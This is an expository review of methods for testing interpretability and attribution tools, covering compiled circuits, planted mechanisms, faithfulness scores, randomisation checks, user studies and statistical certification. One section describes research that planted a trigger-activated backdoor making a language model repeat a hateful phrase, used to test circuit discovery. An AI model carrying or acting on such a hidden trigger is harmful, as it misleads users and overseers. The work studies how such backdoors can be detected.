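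People who use explanations to find faults usually don't know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training data and found that explanations were ineffective at revealing them to such users, especially when the artefact, such as a blurred background, was hard to see. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't. Tests that score only models with a planted shortcut can't detect these false alarms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the artefact is unknown.

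### Compiled programs and specified circuits

Shortcut tests show which inputs a model uses but not how it processes them. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that converts a program into the weights of a transformer, so the whole computation is known. Even then, the correct circuit can depend on how the researcher replaces activations. Miller and colleagues give an example of this in which a connection carried only word positions.

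With a compiled model, the assumption is that a method will perform similarly on trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, give reasons to doubt this. Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and its features never share the same directions in activation space, whereas those of trained networks are thought to overlap. They therefore trained new transformers to contain circuits taken from compiled ones:

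1. Assign each component of the compiled circuit to a component of a larger, untrained transformer.
2. Replace an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the compiled model, and train the new transformer to give the same output.
3. Replace the activation of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise any change in the output.

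An earlier method lacked the third step. Suppose the output should be 3x + 2 and one component computes exactly that, while two components outside the circuit add x and −x. The network passes the second step because the extra terms cancel, but it fails the third because replacing only one of those two components changes the output.

The benchmark has 86 models, including one with a simplified IOI circuit. The 16 models in the main evaluation passed both kinds of replacement test on all validation inputs, so researchers know which components affect the output when the replacement activations come from other inputs for the same task. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

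On these models, ACDC found the circuits significantly better than three of the four other methods tested, and about as well as EAP-IG. Plain EAP, which relies on a single gradient, did badly. However, the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained until they passed every test. The way Gupta and colleagues built the models may therefore partly explain EAP's poor result.

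Locating a circuit doesn't show what each of its components does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) provide 84 semi-synthetic circuits with 163 component descriptions for testing explanations written by AI agents. They found the agents promising but identified reliable validation as the main obstacle.

### Mechanisms planted in language models

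InterpBench models are very small, and each performs only one task. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) instead planted a backdoor in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. If a prompt begins with a trigger tag, the model repeats a hateful phrase.

The fine-tuning changed only 63 small added modules with 64 units each, and examples of the backdoor could update only the first few units of each module. The researchers then searched all the added units for a small set that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Each row of the table gives medians over two or three models.

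| Planted units per module | Share of the found circuit that was planted | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |

In control models without this restriction, the circuits the search found overlapped with the first eight units of each module only about as much as expected by chance. The search results therefore depend on where the backdoor is.

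Removing all the planted units stopped the backdoor on every held-out prompt. This shows that the backdoor needs at least one planted unit, but other units may also contribute, so it doesn't prove that the backdoor lies within the planted set, as Masiak and colleagues claim. Keeping only the planted units reproduced the backdoor in just two of 11 models, although some subset of those units was sufficient in all 11. Evidently, several different circuits can produce the behaviour, so when 61% of a found circuit lies outside the planted set, we can't tell how much of that is error.

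In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules instead of circuits. They fine-tuned 720 language models to answer yes or no according to random decision trees that used one to four of ten input fields. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the others. For models not trained to explain themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool and 79.7% with the best gradient-based method. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate layers favour, did not reliably improve the agent's accuracy. The planted tree is known to predict the model's decisions, but Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model stores it as a tree.

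Results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs.

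Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that a sample of the *Pando* models had lost some general chat ability. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on those whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage may have contributed to the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*.

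### From constructed models to large ones

Using any of these tests to predict how a method will perform on a large trained model requires assuming that the method's errors are similar in size on the test and on the model, or at least that different methods rank in the same order on both.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. A faithfulness score based on output probabilities should be higher for the circuit that better reproduces the full model's behaviour on new prompts. The table shows how often the score was higher for the worse circuit. Edge-SP is a method that learns which connections to keep.

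| Search method | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| **All four** | 8.7% | 18.0% |

The error rate roughly doubled overall from InterpBench to the pretrained models, and EAP-IG went from the lowest rate to the highest. This is partly because the InterpBench tasks were too easy for EAP-IG. Its circuits gave the full model's answer at least 99.7% of the time on all ten, so many pairs were probably tied, and a tie can't count as a wrong preference. The tasks also differed between the two groups, so model size alone may not explain the change. Still, someone who saw only the InterpBench column would have expected EAP-IG to make the fewest such errors on pretrained models.

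Large models differ from constructed ones in several ways that could increase errors. They have more possible interactions between components, so a method that ignores interactions may do well on the small model and badly on the large one. They also have more redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure but appeared to perform the same computation. A benchmark that accepts only one circuit as correct would count the others as errors.

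Large models also represent many features in overlapping directions. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because their single-task models had too few features for a meaningful test. Most weights in compiled models are zero by design, which may favour methods that look for small, isolated circuits. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that tests with planted mechanisms can cover only the kinds of mechanism that researchers know how to induce.

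Gupta and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues reply that failures are still informative, because a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This argument holds if the constructed case is easier in every respect that matters to the method. But in the shortcut tests, it would have led researchers to reject gradient length because it failed on the older LSTM, even though it was the best measure for BERT. The small gradients in InterpBench and the damaged models in *Pando* raise the same concern. A failure disproves the claim that a method works on every network. To reject the method for a particular large model, researchers also need to know why it failed and whether the same cause is present in that model.

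Measuring how errors change with size would better support the premise. Researchers could plant the same mechanism in models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, using several training methods at each size and checking that the models keep their general abilities. They could predict the error at 10 billion parameters before measuring it. A trend through three sizes would not be enough by itself, because a small difference in one error can change the prediction a lot. Errors of 2%, 3% and 4% suggest 6% at 100 billion parameters if they rise by one point per tenfold increase in size. If the third error were 4.5%, the errors could instead be rising by 50% each time, which suggests about 10%. Researchers should also vary redundancy while keeping size fixed, since size may not cause the errors.

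Testing estimates of single components' effects doesn't require planting a known answer, because exact patching is still possible in large models. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, which cover a range of model sizes, the accuracy of the gradient estimate depended much more on the task than on size. On the IOI task, the estimate was about as accurate for the most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2, which is less than one-sixtieth the size. Switching the Llama model to factual prompts more than doubled the error.

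## Testing attributions by removing what they rank highest

Most people who explain a model don't know the correct explanation in advance and can't build a known one into the model, so they rely on tests that need only the model. The most common tests remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how the output changes. The result is usually called a faithfulness score, but there are many such scores, and which attribution does best often depends on which score is used.

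### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of tests for image classifiers that researchers still use. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attributions.
2. Replace them with a constant grey, a few at a time, starting with the highest ranked.
3. After each step, record the probability that the model gives to its original answer.
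4. Plot these probabilities against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area counts as success because it means the probability fell quickly. In the insertion test, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, a large area counts as success.

The two tests can contradict each other even on a very simple model. In the earlier example with A, B and C, now treated as inputs, A and B are redundant sources of 1 unit of output, and C always adds 0.2. The table gives the area as the average height of the curve.

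| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Output during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, A, B (removal effects) | 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.87 | 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C (Shapley values) | 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.87 |
| A, C, B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.93 | 0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.93 |

The third ranking has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Leaving the spare copy, B, until last builds up the output quickly, but reducing the output quickly requires removing both copies first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. That score would put the Shapley ranking first here (0.20, against 0 for the third ranking) but would hide the conflict between insertion and deletion.

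Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps on real images. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), an intervention-based method had the best deletion scores, but a gradient method's broader maps did better on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps improved its method's deletion score, while coarser maps improved its insertion score. The paper prefers deletion because that test starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

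### Inputs unlike the training data

Both curves depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used grey for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They used blur for insertion because sharp edges on a plain background can mislead the model, which might, for instance, mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

Removing pixels gives the model images unlike any in its training data, so its output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that replacement values which remove more information also push images away from the training data faster. Filling the gaps with an image-generating model didn't solve the problem. The insertion test begins with a strange image, so it favours whichever method makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps.

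The model's initial confidence also affects the deletion area. If one response falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 and another from 0.5 to 0, the areas are 0.45 and 0.25, although both responses lose the same proportion at each step. Dividing by the starting value removes this effect but gives unstable results when that value is small. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections of similar initial strength.

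### Removal with retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining the model so that images with missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
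3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with several training runs and several shares of pixels, and compare the results with those from a random ranking.

A method succeeds if accuracy falls further than it does under the random ranking. On ImageNet, the original model was 76.7% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the model was trained on. With retraining, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

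However, ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution describes. Suppose the label equals x₁ in the earlier example, where f = x₁ and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁, but after x₁ is removed, the retrained model uses x₂ and its accuracy stays at 100%. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance, and they remove features in stages so that a sharp drop in accuracy will reveal when the last copy has gone. This detects the redundancy but doesn't show which copy the original model used.

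In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals x₁, and x₂ is unrelated to it. The original attribution ranks x₁ first for some models and x₂ first for others. If it is replaced with one that always ranks x₁ first, ROAR always removes the only feature that predicts the label, so the score improves even though the ranking no longer depends on the model.

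They then tested for the same effect in practice by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74. This is probably because blurring makes ROAR remove solid patches, which are harder for a network to fill in than scattered pixels. On a data set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%, though neither removal used any information about the model. Many of the differences from blurring were small, and the 81 comparisons share data sets, so the counts are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

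*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews a series of later tests that try to correct these faults. ROAD addresses the problem that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole would, and it fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. F-Fidelity and GOAR add protection against unfamiliar inputs. The paper's own test regenerates the input without the removed content and compares the result with that of removing the same number of items at random. Such corrections can leave other biases in place. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved ROAR scores.

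### A test that shares the method's definition

Deletion curves and ROAR use only the order of the features. *Infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the numbers:

1. Draw a change to the input from a chosen distribution, such as setting one random feature to 0.
2. Apply the change and record how far the output falls.
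3. Predict the fall from the attribution. When each change replaces features with their baseline values, the prediction is the sum of those features' credits.
4. Square the difference between the predicted and actual falls, and average it over many draws.

An attribution succeeds if its average squared error is low. The result depends heavily on the distribution used in the first step. The earlier OR function, again with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), is an example. The last column of the table gives the same squared error for adding a feature to the baseline.

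| Attribution | Remove one feature | Remove both | Add one feature to the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal effects (0, 0) | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | **0** | 0.25 |
| Addition effects (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so the first test gives a perfect score to the attribution that gives both features zero credit. This test scores attributions by how well they match removal effects, so it can't show that removal effects are more faithful than Shapley values. The second test gives a perfect score to any credits that sum to 1, even (1, 0).

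Yeh and colleagues prove the general result. Single-feature removal effects minimise infidelity if each change removes one feature, the gradient minimises it if the single-feature changes become vanishingly small, and Shapley values minimise it if the changes remove sets of features weighted as in KernelSHAP. Yeh and colleagues present the distribution of changes as the user's choice of which changes matter, and on that reading the measure is sound. But it is a mistake to treat a low score as evidence for a method without defending the distribution.

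The circularity also affects comparisons between tests. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark, found that faithfulness tests disagreed especially when one worked the same way as the method it was evaluating. Occlusion, a method that covers parts of an image, was a major cause of the disagreement because it closely matches a test that perturbs regions.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) suggests that the Value Zeroing method should in theory have the best possible deletion score when the test tracks changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. This isn't necessarily true when inputs are redundant. In the example with A, B and C, the Shapley ranking had a better deletion score than the ranking by exact removal effects.

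One could also stop treating the score as an independent test and search for the ranking that scores best, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does with the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if those curves measure exactly what the user wants. Because the score then defines the target, it can show how well the search worked but not whether the target was a good one.

### Randomisation checks

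*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed tests of whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. These tests remove no features.

For the parameter test, a researcher computes an attribution for the trained model, replaces the model's weights with random ones, and computes the attribution again. She can randomize the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, or randomize one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others. For the label test, she shuffles the training labels, trains a second model until it has memorised them, and compares its attributions with those of a model trained on the true labels. A method passes each test if its attributions change substantially.

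The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how one compared the maps. Their signed values lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the maps still looked similar and their absolute values remained correlated. Multiplying by the input explains much of the remaining similarity, since a black pixel with value 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever the gradient is.

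Whether a method fails a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained models to classify different objects in images that contained more than one. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images. Its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, and they highlighted the object that determined the label, whereas an edge detector would have highlighted every object. In the original test, the objects that mattered may have coincided with the most visible edges.

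Passing both tests is weak evidence that a method's attributions are good. A program that produced worthless, random attributions would also pass if it used the model's weights as the seed for its random-number generator.

### Scores that contradict each other

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three scores on one synthetic and four public tabular data sets. They trained a linear model and a neural network on each data set, and explained both models with three attribution methods, each with four kinds of baseline. They also included random attributions, which a good score should rank last.

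The first score, PGI, is the average change in the prediction when someone perturbs the *k* highest-ranked features. The second, ablation, perturbs features in ranked order and tracks the model's overall performance. The third, bottleneck distance, measures how much a set of explanations resembles the other sets in the comparison, so bad explanations would score well if they were in the majority.

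In one experiment, Barr and colleagues knew how the sets of explanations should rank, because they had taken exact explanations of a linear model and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. Each score should have worsened steadily as more explanations were shuffled, but only ablation's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were attached to the wrong cases, and PGI didn't change consistently in one direction. Ablation's success is encouraging but limited, since attaching an explanation to the wrong case is a cruder error than, say, ignoring an interaction. On the other data sets, the three scores showed little agreement about which explanations were best.

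PGI's rankings were also inconsistent. On a data set of spam emails, three different baselines ranked first in turn as *k* increased, with changes after 11 and 41 features. With one type of perturbation, random numbers ranked above one of the real explanations. Redundancy can produce such reversals even without noise. In the example with A, B and C, removing the top input lowers the output by 0.2 under the removal ranking and by 0 under the Shapley ranking. Removing the top two inputs lowers it by 0.2 and 1.0, respectively.

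In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang found similar conflicts for text. They proposed judging a score by its *diagnosticity*, meaning how often it ranks a faithful explanation above a random one. This can eliminate bad scores, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two good ones that measure different things.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most of the conflict is of this second kind. They rewrite eight scores in a common form and show that the scores are based on different definitions of what an explanation means. *Sufficiency* tests whether the selected features alone preserve the output, and *comprehensiveness* tests whether removing them destroys it. For the OR function, selecting x₁ alone gives perfect sufficiency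 and the worst possible comprehensiveness. For a logical AND, it gives the reverse. All four results are correct, so better measurement wouldn't reconcile them.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by how the explanation will be used. One of their examples is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the first two factors, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for recent applications, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting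 either of the first two factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking by single corrections doesn't solve the problem either. Credit history and credit use would rank highest, but correcting both lowers the log odds by only 4, because the first correction removes the whole effect. Correcting one of them together with missed payments lowers the log odds by 7, the most for any pair, but neither ranking puts those two factors at the top. Single corrections also fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the OR function. The purpose of the notice rules out some choices but leaves more than one.

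### Usefulness to people

If an explanation's purpose should decide how it is tested, one could measure whether people do better with it instead of scoring it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight definitions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they treat absent features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets, one of which contained real financial transactions. They judged whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some cases came without an explanation, as a control.

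Shapley software usually differs in both algorithm and definition, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. To control for this, the researchers trained neural networks of the same kind to output the Shapley values under each definition in a single step. They checked the results against KernelSHAP with many samples. The top feature matched KernelSHAP's about 90% of the time for two definitions, but only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between explanations to the definitions, not to approximation error. That claim seems too strong for conditional and counterfactual values, because participants would often have seen the wrong feature ranked first.

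In the table, the deletion and insertion scores track the model's uncertainty instead of the probability of one class. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is compared with the average explanation, and confidence and accuracy are compared with having no explanation.

| How absent features get their values | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
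| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Random rows of data (interventional) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Rows similar to the case (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
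| Altered cases with another prediction (counterfactual) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Rows with a chosen model output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The two definitions that participants found least clear were zeros, which had the best deletion score, and rows with a chosen output, which had the best insertion score. In an analysis of individual cases that controlled for case difficulty and participants' experience, no standard score was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

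No definition reliably improved accuracy, though several made people more confident, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn could encourage them to rely on a model too much. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise: the largest odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 70% of the time without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to about 80%, so the study doesn't rule out a useful improvement. It also couldn't show whether the standard scores predict better decisions, because it compared them only with clarity and confidence.

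A clear improvement would have shown that the explanations help people review fraud, but not that they measure causal importance correctly. Suppose a fraud model relies on the time of a purchase, although the card's country is a better sign of fraud. An attribution that wrongly named the country would help analysts catch more fraud than a correct one that named the time. A correct attribution could also be useless to analysts if they already knew which features the model relied on. Participants found the explanations confusing, but this does not make the deletion scores in the table less accurate as descriptions of the model.

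An attribution's usefulness is evidence about causal importance when the task is to predict what the model will do. A researcher could show participants an attribution, ask how the model's output would change if the purchase had been an hour later, and compare their answers with the model's actual output after that change. If they did better than people without the attribution, it must have conveyed something true about how the model responds to that change. If they did badly, the attribution could be wrong, or they could have misread a correct one.

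## Certifying a claim without computing the exact quantity

Sometimes a researcher doesn't need a quantity's exact value, only whether φ is above 0.3 bits, say, or whether three attention heads are enough to carry an answer. He et al. worked out how many experiments it takes to establish one-sided claims like these, and when no number of experiments is enough. Their method uses a *certificate*, a statistical rule for when to assert a claim, which keeps the probability of asserting a false claim below a fixed limit (5% in their experiments). The experimenter can check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the rule lets her assert the claim. If it never does, she learns little, because the claim could be false or just too close to the threshold.

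### The minimum cost of a claim

Suppose a set of heads passes a test on 95% of prompts, and we want to certify that it passes on more than 90%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a pass rate of exactly 90%. The average evidence against it per prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rates, 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) = 0.0167 nats.

He and colleagues generalise this to an *information distance*:

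D* = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials used for experiment a. Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under the true mechanism and under θ′. D* is the evidence per trial against the nearest θ′ when the experimenter divides her trials optimally.

If D* is 0, no number of trials can certify the claim. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average, where α is the permitted probability of error. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01 nats, the minimum is about 300 trials. In the example it is about 180, but it would be about 5,200 if the set passed on only 91% of prompts. The required number of trials grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap.

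The experimenter doesn't need to know D* to use a certificate. In one version, she averages the probability of her results over all possible pass rates, using fixed weights, and divides this average by the highest probability that any rate of 90% or less would give them. She asserts the claim once this ratio reaches 1/α = 20. If the claim is false, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After n passes and no failures, the ratio is 1/[(n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ], which first reaches 20 at n = 69. Someone who had guessed in advance that the set never fails could have stopped after 29 passes, since 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05. The other 40 passes are needed because the experimenter doesn't know the rate in advance. He et al. prove that these extra tests become a negligible fraction of the total as α shrinks. At the 5% level, their certificates typically took 3 to 20 times the minimum number of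 tests.

### Experiments that carry no evidence

He and colleagues constructed two four-unit systems, a recurrent network and a chain, with identical behaviour but different values of φ. In the recurrent network, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three were on, and is right 78% to 85% of the time. In the chain, the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit and reads an output two steps later. In both systems, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever states the other units started in. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. D* is 0 for this experiment, so we cannot certify that the recurrent network's φ is positive from input–output data, however much we collect.

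Recording one interior unit distinguishes the two systems with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials, and recording all four interior units does so after about four. The outputs also differ at delays of one or three steps. However, for every recurrent network and every delay, some feed-forward network has the same behaviour at that delay and a φ of 0.

Incomplete recordings can cause the same problem. In one four-unit network, data on three of the units after a single update were compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, depending on the reliability of the fourth unit. A valid 95% interval must include each end of that range at least 95% of the time, so it must include both ends at least 90% of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02 bits, however much of this data the experimenter collects. That is most of the possible range, since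 no four-unit system can have a φ above 1.21 bits.

Longer recordings don't always help. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, reliabilities of 70% and 90% produce the same recordings as 75% and 82%. Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen state, even once, makes the two cases distinguishable. Brain recordings miss most neurons, so limited access to neurons could be as serious an obstacle to measuring φ as computing time.

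### Jumps in φ

Even with complete recordings, φ can be hard to measure because a small change in the system can make it jump. The theory selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection but reports that cut's total loss. Suppose each of four units takes input from the other three, with a reliability of about 0.822. Severing one unit's three inputs loses 0.33 bits, and severing all twelve connections loses 1.31 bits, so both cuts lose 0.11 bits per connection. The theory breaks the tie by choosing the larger total, which its 2025 revision caps at 1.13 bits. If one unit is even slightly less reliable than the others, severing only its inputs loses the least per connection, and φ drops from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.

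Exact ties are rare, but jumps also occur without them. Along 1,976 random paths through the parameters of random four-unit networks, He and colleagues found 849 jumps, 99% of which changed φ by at least a quarter. The selection rule causes the drop at the tie, since a variant that selects by the same loss it reports has no jump there. The full set of distinctions and relations, from which the theory computes Φ, changed by only 0.02% when one unit's reliability fell by 0.0001.

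A claim can therefore be true by a wide margin and still take a lot of computation to certify. The table is for the claim that φ exceeds 0.5 bits in a network without ties, where φ jumps from below 0.273 bits to above 0.870. Distance is measured in bits of one unit's log-reliability.

| Distance from the jump | Margin by which the claim is true | Minimum average number of trials | Median number of trials used |
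| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.43 bits | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 bits | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.0025 | 0.39 bits | 800,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.000625 | 0.39 bits | 13 million | 176 million |

The margin hardly changes, while the resources required increase more than 7,000-fold. This happens because networks with φ below 0.273 become harder and harder to distinguish from the true one.

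Fitting a model of the system and computing φ from the fit doesn't avoid this. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks of the correct form to data from 200 random networks. With 262,144 observed transitions, the surrogates typically predicted each transition to within 0.00004 nats, yet about 1% of them had a φ that was off by more than 20%. With 1,024 transitions, φ was off by that much in 16% of surrogates for networks with mostly excitatory connections and 54% for those with mixed signs. More data helps, but prediction quality doesn't show which surrogates have the wrong φ.

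A one-sided claim can still be certified where the exact quantity jumps. At the tie described above, φ is 1.13 bits. Ordinary estimates from 65,536 transitions were wrong by 0.80 bits on average, but lower bounds from the same amount of data certified that φ exceeds 0.31 bits in all 256 data sets. The lower bounds also certified this just beyond the tie. The claim is correct but weak at the tie, where no valid lower bound can reliably do much better without further assumptions, because networks arbitrarily close to the tied one have a φ of 0.33 bits.

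Stronger claims about φ require stronger assumptions. He and colleagues certified that φ exceeds 1.004 bits in a network from a median of 39,000 transitions. They knew the network's wiring, so they had to estimate only four reliabilities. A method that let all 64 transition probabilities vary freely needed 7.5 million transitions. The first method also relies on an exact description of every mechanism that would make the claim false. They derived that description for a special class of parity networks, but nobody has derived one for a brain.

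### Equally accurate models with different circuits

He and colleagues define circuit size using a form of activation patching called an *interchange intervention*. They run a language model on a prompt from the indirect object identification (IOI) task and on a donor prompt that repeats the other name, which switches the correct answer. At the last word, they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the donor run. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

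The table compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The success rates are exact for 2,048 pairs of prompts. The last column gives the median number of trials needed to certify the circuit size at the 90% threshold as an upper limit.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Trials |
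| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

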